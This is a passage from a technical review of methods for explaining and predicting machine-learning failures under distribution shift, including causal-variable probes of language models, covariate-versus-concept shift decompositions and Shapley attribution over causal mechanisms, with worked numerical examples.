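3. Compare the output with the one the algorithm implies. If the new prompt's position is "first", the output should change from "Peter" to "Anna".
4. Repeat this with k familiar prompts and take the share of matches as the score. A low score predicts that the answer to the new prompt is wrong.

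The reasoning is that a properly computed variable should work in any context. If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer in some other way.

*Value probing* avoids the k extra runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", from the subspace. For a new prompt, the score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any value. They take a low score as a sign of a wrong answer, because it means that the activations don't clearly indicate any of the values.

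They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows one of the two changes they made for each task, and its last four columns are AUCs.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after (%) | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
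|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency format | 96, 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 98, 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90, 78 | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65, 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97, 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

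Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was smaller, and sometimes absent, on familiar prompts. On the price task, the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts (0.955 to 0.907) but dropped to 0.627 with the new currency format. Value probing was less dependable, scoring only 0.603 on factual recall even with familiar prompts.

Counterfactual simulation also needs a way to recognise the answer in the model's output. When Huang and colleagues compared only the first few tokens, the method's score on the price task with the new currency format was 0.624, no better than confidence. Variables that affect the output also don't always predict correctness well. Swapping some early-layer activations strongly affected the output, but those activations were weakly related to correctness, probably because the model computes them easily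 whether or not it answers correctly.

### How far the two results conflict

The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups predict different things. Li and colleagues use the presence of an attention pattern in a model to predict which rule the model has learned. Huang and colleagues use the state of a variable on a given prompt to predict whether one model will answer that prompt correctly. A sign-matching head can be common in models that nest and still interfere with nesting, but knowing this doesn't tell us which strings a given model will misclassify.

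The data also changes in different ways. The changed prompts require the same procedure as the familiar ones, so it makes sense to check whether the model still follows it. Two procedures that always gave the same answers on the training data give different answers on the new bracket strings.

Huang and colleagues claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The question-forming models may be a counterexample, since their heads predicted the rule even though ablating them had no effect. However, backups may have hidden the heads' contribution. Some of Huang and colleagues' own results are also hard to reconcile with the claim. When they reworded the prompts in the names task, a correctness probe on activations outside the causal subspace had an AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the same kind of probe on the causal variable. A causal role is therefore a good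 reason to expect a feature to remain informative on new data, but it doesn't guarantee this, and other features can be informative too.

Neither study explains an accuracy gap. In the names task, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the language changed. Counterfactual simulation identified the wrong answers almost perfectly, but it doesn't show why the change of language interferes with the computation.

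### Removing suspect features from an intrusion detector

An ablation can also have almost no effect on familiar data but a very large effect on new data when the classifier is retrained each time. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained XGBoost to detect attacks in records of network traffic and tested it on a second network. One suspect feature was time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each step through the network. In the training data, different machines had produced the attacks and the harmless traffic, so the classifier could use the counter to predict the label without learning how the traffic behaved.

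Atif and Ali removed suspect features in three stages, retraining each time. Both test sets contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless records.

| Removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, new network | Attacks missed (%) | False alarms (%) | Accuracy, new network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6 | 38 | 33 |
| Packet lengths as well | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5 | 4 | 49 |
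| Three further connection features as well | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9 | 27 | 80 |

F1 on the same network showed no sign that these features mattered, but on the new network, removing them made F1 fall and then rise steeply. Atif and Ali suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that packet lengths carried both clues to the equipment and some information about attacks that was valid on both networks. Removing them would then have discarded the useful information while other misleading features remained.

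Partial removal can do harm in this way. In the version of the two-cue example with three core cues, suppose a researcher wrongly suspects one core cue, removes it and retrains. The remaining two have a combined weight of 2.77, less than the shortcut's 2.94, so the classifier's predictions now always follow the shortcut. Source accuracy falls only from 96.8% to 95%, but target accuracy falls from 75.2% to 50%, because the discarded cue had helped correct some of the shortcut's errors. Removing the shortcut as well raises target accuracy to 80%.

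Whether this happened in the intrusion detector is less clear, because F1 ignores harmless records that the classifier correctly leaves alone. With equal classes, the false-alarm rate follows from F1 and the share of attacks caught, R:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

This gives the 27% that Atif and Ali report for the third stage, and the 38% and 4% in the table for the first two. The accuracies follow from these figures. At the first stage, the classifier was right only 33% of the time, well below chance, so its remaining features tended to indicate the wrong class on the new network. Removing packet lengths eliminated most of the false alarms and raised accuracy to 49%, even though the classifier missed slightly more attacks.

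Atif and Ali also conclude that the misleading information was spread over many features. They didn't test removing only the last three, which might have been enough. They also don't report a score on the new network with all 38 features, so the effect of removing time-to-live is unknown. They chose the final set because it did best on that network, which somewhat inflates its score there. When they used the same 29 features to train on the second network and test on the first, F1 was 0.073 and accuracy was no better than chance. So the features that allow a classifier to transfer can depend on the direction of transfer.

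### Predicting failure from the shape of representations

Some researchers measure a whole network, rather than studying the roles of its individual components, to predict how well it will do on new data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare these measurements to biomarkers such as cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood the biology. In an image classifier, the activations for all pictures of one class form a cloud of points. Networks tended to do worse on new classes when two measures of these clouds were low, perhaps because they had specialised too narrowly in their training classes. One measure is effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the clouds spread, with more weight on the points that matter for separating classes. The other is utility,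 which approaches zero when the clouds collapse to single points.

Chou and colleagues tested this on 20 network designs, each published in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. They fitted a linear classifier to each version's activations on nine other image collections. The two measures gave a clear prediction for 14 of the designs, and 92 of the 126 resulting comparisons (73%) matched it. The version with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37% of comparisons, apparently across all 20 designs.

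However, the measures favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%, and the measures did better than that only because of the one remaining design. The stronger evidence comes from the controlled experiments, in which Chou and colleagues trained many networks themselves and found the same pattern across several designs. The pattern held only for new classes, though. When the classes stayed the same and the images were blurred or noisy, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor.

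Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, also derive their measures from graphs that link neighbouring activations. They use these measures to choose among saved versions of a model without labels from the new data. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, object that two networks can have the same activations but compute them along different paths. They therefore compare the paths. A network scores high if it uses similar connections for the same class in different types of image and different connections for different classes. Across 48 networks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar image types, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard comparisons of activations. They prove that a network with perfect accuracy everywhere must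 preserve its paths. For imperfect networks, they assume that a higher score goes with higher accuracy, and they support this with the correlation.

A simpler predictor, accuracy on familiar image types, may do about as well. *Inside-Out*, a study of image transformers, used the same collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Across its 12 pairings of familiar and new image types, accuracy on the familiar type had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new type, compared with 0.90 for the best of the study's internal measures. The networks differed from those of Banerjee and colleagues, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

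A measure that predicts errors perfectly might not explain what causes them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that small circuits obtained after further training ranked a language model's errors with a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unchanged model. The difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers would have an AUC of 1, because the test defines errors by that difference, but it would not explain why the model makes them.

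More often, a predictor and a failure have a common cause. The older and newer ImageNet networks were trained with different recipes, which could affect both the shape of their activations and how well the networks transfer. If so, restoring the lost dimensions might not improve transfer, just as removing the sign-matching heads did not make the bracket models worse at nesting. Chou and colleagues suggest training networks with a penalty that acts directly on the geometry, but leave this to future work.

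## Splitting the gap into shifts in inputs and shifts in labels

A transfer gap compares one classifier on two datasets, so apart from chance, the difference between the two scores must come from the data. Researchers can therefore divide the gap according to what changed between the datasets, even if they don't know how the classifier works. The usual division starts by writing the joint distribution of inputs and labels as a product:

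$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), and concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose researchers train a model on census records from one American state to predict whether a person has a job, then use it in another state. It is covariate shift if the second state has more of the kind of people the model often misclassifies, and concept shift if people with identical records are less likely to have a job there.

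Covariate shift and concept shift need different remedies. Under covariate shift, the source labels are still correct, so developers can retrain on the source data with extra weight on the examples that resemble the target, or collect more examples of the kinds the source lacks. Under concept shift, training on the source labels produces a rule that is wrong for the target, and no reweighting corrects it. Developers then need labelled examples from the target, or an additional input that makes the relationship between inputs and labels the same in both datasets.

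### A three-part split

Real gaps usually involve both kinds of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced a method called DISDE that measures how much each contributes. Let R_P(x) be the classifier's average error on examples with input x from the source distribution P, and let R_Q(x) be the same average for the target distribution Q. Comparing R_P with R_Q on the same inputs isolates concept shift. But each is defined only for inputs that occur in its own distribution, so the comparison has to use inputs that occur in both.

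Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here p, q and s are the densities of the inputs under P, Q and S. Nobody can draw examples from S directly, but reweighting the existing examples has the same effect:

1. Pool the inputs from both datasets and train a second classifier to tell which dataset each came from. Let π(x) be the probability it gives to the target.
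2. Weight each source example by π(x) and each target example by 1 − π(x). (These weights assume samples of equal size; unequal samples need a correction.)
3. Compute the original classifier's weighted error on each dataset.

A source example with π(x) = 0.5 counts ten times as much as one with π(x) = 0.05, because the second looks like nothing in the target. The two weighted errors estimate the average of R_P and of R_Q over the shared inputs. Together with the ordinary errors on the two datasets, they split the gap into three terms:

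$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed link to labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

Suppose a classifier's error is 10% on the source and 22% on the target. On the shared inputs, its error is 13% with the source's labels and 18% with the target's. The first term is 13 − 10 = 3 points, which the classifier loses because the shared inputs are harder than the average source input. The second is 18 − 13 = 5 points, which it loses because the labels on those inputs have changed. The remaining 22 − 18 = 4 points come from inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. Reweighting the source data might recover some of the first 3 points. The 5 points call for target labels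 or a new input column, and the last 4 call for more examples of the inputs that the source has few or none of.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to employment records and to satellite images that show how land is used. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Source and target | Harder but familiar | Changed link | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
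| Employment, only people up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the first row, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues built this case by leaving education out of the model's inputs. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same recorded attributes have different chances of being employed in the two states. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of that gain would have occurred without any shift, because education also makes the model more accurate in general.

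The two rows on age show that the method can recognise covariate shift but is only a rough guide to the remedy. When the training data included nobody over 25, the method attributed nearly the whole loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on more examples from all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, it still attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, which would suggest collecting new data, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary and advise treating them as similar in practice.

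For the satellite images, they split the loss using the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Domain-adversarial training is designed to remove covariate shift in those features by making them look the same for source and target images. It largely succeeded, but the total loss hardly changed (7.0 points compared with 7.4) because images with similar features now had different labels. The same gap can therefore count as covariate shift in one set of features and concept shift in another. This may also help explain Fomin's mixed results from penalising features that reveal which dataset a prompt came from, since making datasets indistinguishable doesn't ensure that a feature means the same thing in all of them.

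### Which variables carry the shift

A large concept term shows that the relationship between the inputs and the label changed, but not which columns are involved, and a hospital database may have hundreds. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, split the loss first by type of shift and then by column. They divide the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and the remaining columns Z. They then replace the source's P(W), P(Z|W) and P(Y|W,Z) with the target's, one after another, and record how much loss each replacement adds.

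To divide the second or third of these losses among the columns, they imagine a partial shift, in which only some of the columns in Z are responsible for the change. A partial shift scores well if it adds loss in the same groups of people as the full shift does. Let Δ be the loss that the full shift adds in a group and Δ_s the loss that a partial shift in columns s adds there. The score is

$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

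Suppose two groups are equally large, and the full shift adds 0 points of error in the first and 20 in the second. A partial shift in income that adds 0 and 15 points scores 1 − 25/400 = 0.94. A partial shift in another column that adds 10 points in each group matches the full shift's average but scores only 1 − 200/400 = 0.5, because half of the error it adds is in the group where the full shift adds none.

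A column's importance is its Shapley value, which is how much it raises the score on average when added to each possible set of the other columns. Two columns that carry the same information therefore share the credit equally, instead of both looking irrelevant, as the two copies of the shortcut did.

Feng and colleagues used the method on a neural network they had trained on data from Nebraska to predict whether people had public health insurance. Its accuracy was 84% in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. Most of the loss came from concept shift, and annual income contributed much more to that shift than any other column. They suggest that the cost of living may differ between the two states, so that the same income means something different in each, but didn't test this.

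### Finding a small correction

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the smallest change to the old model that would make it fit the new labels. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model's score h(x) fixed and uses labelled target data to learn a correction:

$$\text{new score}(x) = h(x) + \delta_1 x_1 + \dots + \delta_p x_p$$

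A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero. The columns with nonzero coefficients are the ones whose link to the label appears to have changed.

The two-cue classifier's source score is 1.39c + 2.94s. In the target, where the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, the best score is 1.39c. The correction needed is therefore 0 for the core cue and −2.94 for the shortcut, which identifies the shortcut as the input that changed. A list of the features the classifier relies on would not show this, because the classifier would rely on the shortcut just as much if it had stayed reliable and both corrections were zero. With two identical copies of the shortcut, however, the data determine only the sum of the two copies' corrections, so SGShift could select either copy or both.

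A column can also receive a nonzero coefficient by chance. One version of SGShift guards against this by adding an artificial copy of every column, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real columns, but no link to the label beyond what the real columns already explain. The method selects a column only if it does clearly better than its copy. Lyu and colleagues tested this version on medical records in which they had changed how the labels depended on a few known columns. It ranked those columns above the others with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.99.

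Lyu and colleagues also tried SGShift on three sets of medical data with natural shifts, such as COVID-19 records from before and after the Omicron variant. Corrections that used less than a third of the columns recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in some cases a single column was enough. Reweighting the source data to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, so they conclude that covariate shift alone can't explain the losses.

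The failure of reweighting is weak evidence for that conclusion. Lyu and colleagues note that the samples may have been too small for it to work. A more basic problem, which follows from Nastl and Hardt's argument about tabular data, is that reweighting can't improve a classifier that is already the best possible for every input, even when covariate shift causes the whole gap. The success of the corrections is better evidence, because no correction would help such a classifier under pure covariate shift. The main alternative explanation is that the source model fitted some kinds of people badly from the start, and those people were more common in the target data. Lyu and colleagues have a version of SGShift that tries to account for such errors with a correction shared by both datasets.

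In their genetic example, a model that used the activity of 1,000 genes to recognise lupus, an autoimmune disease, had an AUC of 1.0 on Europeans and 0.84 on Asians. SGShift with knockoffs selected six genes, several of them linked to variants common in Europeans and rare in East Asians. This version only selects columns and doesn't correct the model, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.16 drop in AUC the six genes account for. Lyu and colleagues say that the method tests for differences in prediction and isn't designed to find biological causes.

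### Testing an explanation in the groups that lose most

Accuracy can fall much more in part of the data than it does on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a pair of statistical tests, called SHIFT, for finding and explaining such losses. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth acting on, for example 5% of the data and 5 points of accuracy. The first test checks whether covariate shift or concept shift has caused a loss above that threshold in any subgroup of at least the chosen size. If so, the second test checks whether a shift in only a candidate set of columns reproduces the loss to within the same threshold in every such subgroup.

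Unlike most significance tests, the second test takes as its null hypothesis that the candidate does explain the loss, and SHIFT flags the candidate if the data fail to reject this. A flag therefore means only that the data did not rule out the explanation, and with little data, the test can fail to rule out bad explanations too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are likely to flag more candidates than necessary, and they regard a flagged set of columns as something for an expert to investigate.

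In their clearest example, Singh and colleagues took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict whether heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days, and applied it to a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading candidate for both covariate and concept shift was the number of visits to an emergency department, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

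This is much stronger evidence than the flag, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the loss again. It is still incomplete, because a loss that is no longer significant isn't necessarily zero, and the published result concerns covariate shift, although SHIFT had also flagged the same column for concept shift.

Singh and colleagues also studied health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, where their leading explanation was demographics. This is compatible with the earlier finding about income, because the explanation a method gives depends on which columns it holds apart and how it groups the rest. Feng and colleagues had put age, sex and race among the baseline variables, and every partial concept shift they considered allowed the effect of those three to change. Income was therefore the most important of the remaining columns. SHIFT treated demographics as a candidate explanation,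 in a group that also included marital status and citizenship.

A poorly fitting threshold could account for some, but not all, of the loss in Louisiana, where 40.4% of people had public insurance compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. Moving a threshold doesn't change AUC, but updating the model with Louisiana labels for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic columns, raised the AUC from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining on all the columns for everyone gave an AUC of 73.0. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so this is only modest evidence that SHIFT selected the right columns.

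### Overlap, labels and readable columns

All these comparisons of labels need inputs that occur in both datasets. When the datasets barely overlap, the classifier in DISDE's first step can separate nearly all their examples, and the shared distribution consists of a few unusual ones. This would probably happen with Fomin's prompt datasets, which are easy to tell apart. Poor overlap also makes the third term harder to interpret. If the target's unfamiliar inputs are labeled by a different rule, the extra errors count as covariate shift, because the source has no labels for those inputs. In the worked example, the 4 points from unfamiliar inputs could include some concept shift.

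The split also applies only to measures that average a loss over single examples. Accuracy is such a measure, but AUC compares pairs of examples and F1 is a ratio of totals. The method could therefore split gaps in the accuracies of Fomin's detectors, but not directly in their AUCs. Because the method divides a transfer gap, it counts errors that any model would make on harder inputs, such as densely sown wheat, as covariate shift.

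Measuring concept shift requires labels from the target. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, tried to do without them by making assumptions about how the data changed. Their method reweights the source examples as little as possible while making chosen statistics, such as the share of people in each income band, match the target. To explain a shift, it looks for the smallest set of columns that, when matched this way, make the whole source dataset resemble the target. This works only if the shift began in a few columns and the rest of the data still depends on them as it did in the source. If the target's annotators applied a different rule to the same inputs, the unlabelled data would not show it.

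Amoukou and colleagues tested the explanations on datasets that they had split artificially, one column at a time, so they knew which column was responsible for each shift. Their method found that column more often than its competitors in most comparisons. They didn't score its explanations of natural shifts between American states and years, for which no right answer was available. However, their results on improving models are relevant to natural gaps. When they adapted a flexible tree-based model to the most harmful covariate shifts, reweighted source data improved its performance by 24.5%, compared with 24.2% for the same data without weights. Reweighting helped much more with a linear model that couldn't represent the true relationship. A large covariate term therefore doesn't guarantee that reweighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, will work.

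The methods that identify specific variables also need columns that a person can interpret, such as income or a diagnosis, rather than single pixels or activations. Singh and colleagues had this problem with a classifier of toxic internet comments, whose accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women. SHIFT, applied to 768 internal activations, found evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in some subgroup, but no evidence that concept shift had. The result didn't show what distinguished the affected comments, so the researchers examined them with the help of a language model and found more discussion of politics, race and identity. This doesn't show that those topics caused the errors.

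SAE features could in principle serve as readable columns for text, if they represent the concepts their descriptions suggest. But because some features are redundant with each other, there would often be several equally good candidates.

### One change, several terms

Even when the split is precise, the size of the concept term doesn't identify its cause, and different causes need different repairs. In the Maryland example above, the concept shift arose because a column was missing and the distribution of education differed between the states. At the hospitals, it arose because a column had the same name but a different definition. A new labelling rule, like the states' different rules for food stamps, would also produce a concept term.

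A concept term also doesn't show that the loss can be repaired. In the example with only a core cue, the cue's two values are equally common in both datasets, so DISDE assigns the whole 15-point loss to the changed link between cue and label, whether noisier inputs or reversed labels caused it. No classifier that uses only this cue could recover those points.

Descriptions of covariate shift are just as ambiguous. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, explain a shift with a rule that maps each source example to a point in the target, and note that many rules fit the same data unless one makes assumptions. Suppose half the source patients have a score of 0 and half a score of 1, while in the target half have 1 and half have 2. Every patient's score may have risen by one, perhaps because of a new measuring device. Or the patients with a score of 1 may have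 stayed the same, while patients with a score of 2 replaced those with 0. Methods that divide a loss over a known causal graph can use the graph to rule out some of these explanations, but the methods described here don't have such a graph.

A single change can also appear in all three terms. In the original two-cue example, only the shortcut's agreement with the label changes, falling from 95% to 50%. This also lowers the shortcut's agreement with the core cue from 77% of inputs in the source to 50% in the target, so the inputs shift as well. Applying DISDE's formulas to the classifier that follows the shortcut gives an error of 5% on the source, 6.8% on the shared inputs with the source's labels, 40.5% on the shared inputs with the target's labels, and 50% on the target. Of the 45-point gap, 33.7 points count as concept shift and 11.3 as covariate shift. A developer who read these as separate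 faults might look for a problem with how the inputs were collected, even though the whole gap comes from the change in how often the shortcut agrees with the label.

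## Attributing the gap to causal mechanisms in the data

The decomposition split the two-cue classifier's 45-point gap between covariate shift and concept shift, although only one thing had changed. Dividing the data into P(X) and P(Y|X) treats the inputs as if they came before the label. For these e-mails, the label more plausibly came first, since a sender decides whether to attack and that decision affects both the wording and the formatting.

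A causal graph records this kind of order. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects directly, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X_j are its parents, PA_j. For the e-mails, one arrow runs from the label y to the core cue c and another from y to the shortcut s. Given a graph, the joint distribution of the variables is a product with one factor for each of them:

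$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(X_j\mid PA_j)$$

Each factor is a causal mechanism, the process that generates one variable from its direct causes. If a variable has no direct causes, its factor is its own distribution. The product for the e-mails is P(y)P(c|y)P(s|y), and only P(s|y) differs between the source and the target, so that mechanism accounts for the whole gap.

A variable's distribution can also change while its mechanism stays the same. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes a change in a mechanism itself from a change that starts in a variable without parents and spreads through stable mechanisms. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, the average blood pressure of its patients will probably rise, even though age affects blood pressure the same way as before.

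### From changed data to changed accuracy

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, used this idea to attribute the difference between two datasets. They treat the second dataset as the first with some of its mechanisms replaced. If T is the set of replaced mechanisms and P̃ marks the new versions, the new joint distribution is

$$P^{T}=\prod_{j\in T}\tilde P(X_j\mid PA_j)\prod_{j\notin T}P(X_j\mid PA_j)$$

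The Kullback-Leibler divergence is one measure of the size of the change. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new data, and it splits exactly into one term per mechanism. A change in a summary of one variable, such as average income, doesn't split this way, because the effect of replacing one mechanism can depend on which others have already been replaced. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore average each mechanism's effect over every order of replacement, which gives the mechanism a Shapley value, as in Feng and colleagues' method for columns.

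Two samples always differ a little by chance, so the method first tests which mechanisms have changed. It adds a variable that records which dataset each example came from, and checks whether X_j still depends on that variable once the parents of X_j are known. If it doesn't, the mechanism for X_j gets no share of the gap.

Their main example compares men's and women's incomes in 30,718 American census records from 1994. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the difference in average income to P(occupation | education), because men and women with the same education had different occupations. However, the data record the level of education but not the subject, and Budhathoki and colleagues suggest that men and women tend to study different subjects. If so, this mechanism may differ partly because the data omit a variable, as in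 the Maryland example.

These shares describe only the data. A mechanism can change a lot without affecting a classifier's score, and a small change can lower the score substantially. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to divide up a change in a model's performance instead.

### Why the graph has to come from outside the data

Zhang and colleagues begin with an example where the same loss of performance has two different causes. A model predicts a number Y as φX, and its loss is the squared error. In the first version, Y causes X. Y has mean μ₁ and variance 1, X equals Y plus random noise, and the mean of Y shifts to μ₂ in the target data. In the second version, X causes Y in the same way, and the mean of X shifts.

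The model's error is (1−φ)Y minus some noise in the first version, and (1−φ)X plus some noise in the second. The noise adds the same amount to the loss on both datasets, so only the change in the mean matters. In both versions, the loss rises by

$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

With φ = 0.5, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 2, this is 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The whole rise comes from the mechanism for Y in the first version and from the mechanism for X in the second.

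The data contain more information than the loss, but not enough to identify which causal mechanism changed, because either direction of causation can reproduce both datasets exactly. Suppose Y causes X, but a researcher assumes the reverse. The best prediction of Y from X moves from ½X to ½X + 1, so the researcher would attribute the entire gap of 1.0 to a change in P(Y|X) and call it concept shift, although the only real change was in how large Y tends to be.

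One clue to the right direction is the number of mechanisms that must have changed. With the correct graph, only one has changed, while the wrong graph needs changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X). A researcher who believes that few mechanisms change at a time can prefer the graph that needs only one change. But this is another assumption, and a hospital that takes on different patients and changes its record-keeping in the same year would violate it.

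### How the attribution works

Zhang and colleagues treat the mechanisms as players in a cooperative game, where the result depends on which players take part. A group C of mechanisms defines a hybrid distribution in which the members of C take their target form and all the others keep their source form. The value of the group, Val(C), is the model's loss under the hybrid distribution minus its loss on the source. No hybrid dataset exists, so they estimate its loss by reweighting source examples:

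1. For each mechanism, train two classifiers to tell source examples from target examples. One sees the variable and its parents, and the other sees only the parents.
2. Divide the first classifier's odds that an example came from the target by the second's. This gives the example's weight for that mechanism.
3. For each group C, multiply the weights of its members and compute the model's weighted loss on the source examples.
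4. Combine the values of all the groups into a Shapley value for each mechanism.

Suppose an example has a 60% chance of coming from the target given the parents alone, and a 75% chance given both the parents and the variable. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, so the weight is 2. This value is therefore twice as common in the target as in the source, given its parents.

For the last step, take two mechanisms. Changing the first alone costs 4 points of accuracy, changing the second alone costs 2, and changing both costs 10. If the first changes first, it accounts for 4 points and the second for the remaining 6. In the other order, the second accounts for 2 points and the first for 8. The averages are (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points for the first mechanism and (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for the second. The general formula for n mechanisms is

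$$\text{share}(d)=\sum_{C\not\ni d}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\big[\text{Val}(C\cup\{d\})-\text{Val}(C)\big]$$

The shares always add up to the gap. A mechanism's share is zero if the mechanism didn't change or if its change never affects the loss, and negative if its change reduced the loss.

The accuracy recovered by restoring a mechanism to its source form can differ from that mechanism's share of the gap. In the example, restoring the first mechanism would raise accuracy by 8 points, although its share is 6, because only the 2-point loss that the second causes alone would remain. Restoring the second would raise accuracy by 6 points, although its share is 4. Of the 10 points, 4 are lost only when both mechanisms change. The Shapley value divides those 4 points equally between the mechanisms, but restoring either one would recover all of them.

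### Tests with known answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on several datasets where they controlled the shift. In one, they generated 20,000 examples in which a background variable G was strongly correlated with the label. G wasn't one of the model's inputs, but the model could infer it from them. They then changed two mechanisms: the link between G and the label, and the link between the label and an input to which the model gave little weight. The method assigned all of the lost accuracy to the first change. A comparison method that combined tests for shifted inputs with feature attributions could not do this, because feature attributions can assign the loss only to the model's inputs, and the harmful change was in the mechanism for the label.

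The shares also depend on the model. On ColoredMNIST, a network with ordinary training relied on colour. When the link between colour and label changed, the method attributed the lost accuracy to that mechanism. A second network, trained to do well on its worst group of examples, lost almost no accuracy from the same change. It lost a lot of accuracy when Zhang and colleagues changed the mechanism that generates the image, which made the digit's shape a less reliable guide to the label.

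A harder test used artificial photographs of faces. A generator produced the images from nine attributes, such as baldness and smiling, using a causal graph the researchers chose, and a classifier predicted gender from the image alone. The researchers altered between one and six of the attributes' mechanisms, then selected the same number of mechanisms with the largest shares of the accuracy gap and checked how many of them had been altered. The share of correct picks was 100% with one altered mechanism, 72% with two, and between 85% and 93% with three to six. The later figures are less impressive because picking six of nine mechanisms at random would be right 67% of the time. However, some of the altered mechanisms may not have affected accuracy, and the method is right to give those no share.

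### Hospital data

The tests on real data are less conclusive because nobody knows each mechanism's correct share of the gap. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwest to predict who would die, and tested it in the South. They skewed the training data young by keeping patients under 63 at five times the rate of older ones. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.0366 worse in the South. They attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained, the gap shrank by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age, a shift they had created themselves, but it doesn't show whether the method correctly divided the other 70% among vital signs, laboratory results and the remaining mechanisms.

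The small sample is another reason for caution. The researchers used only 250 patients from the South, to imitate a new deployment. In a separate simulation with one input and one label, they could compare the estimated shares with the exact ones. The true share for P(Y|X) was 0.169. With 5,000 examples and the type of classifier they used elsewhere, the estimate's root-mean-square error was about 0.17, as large as the share itself. With 50,000 examples, it was about 0.04.

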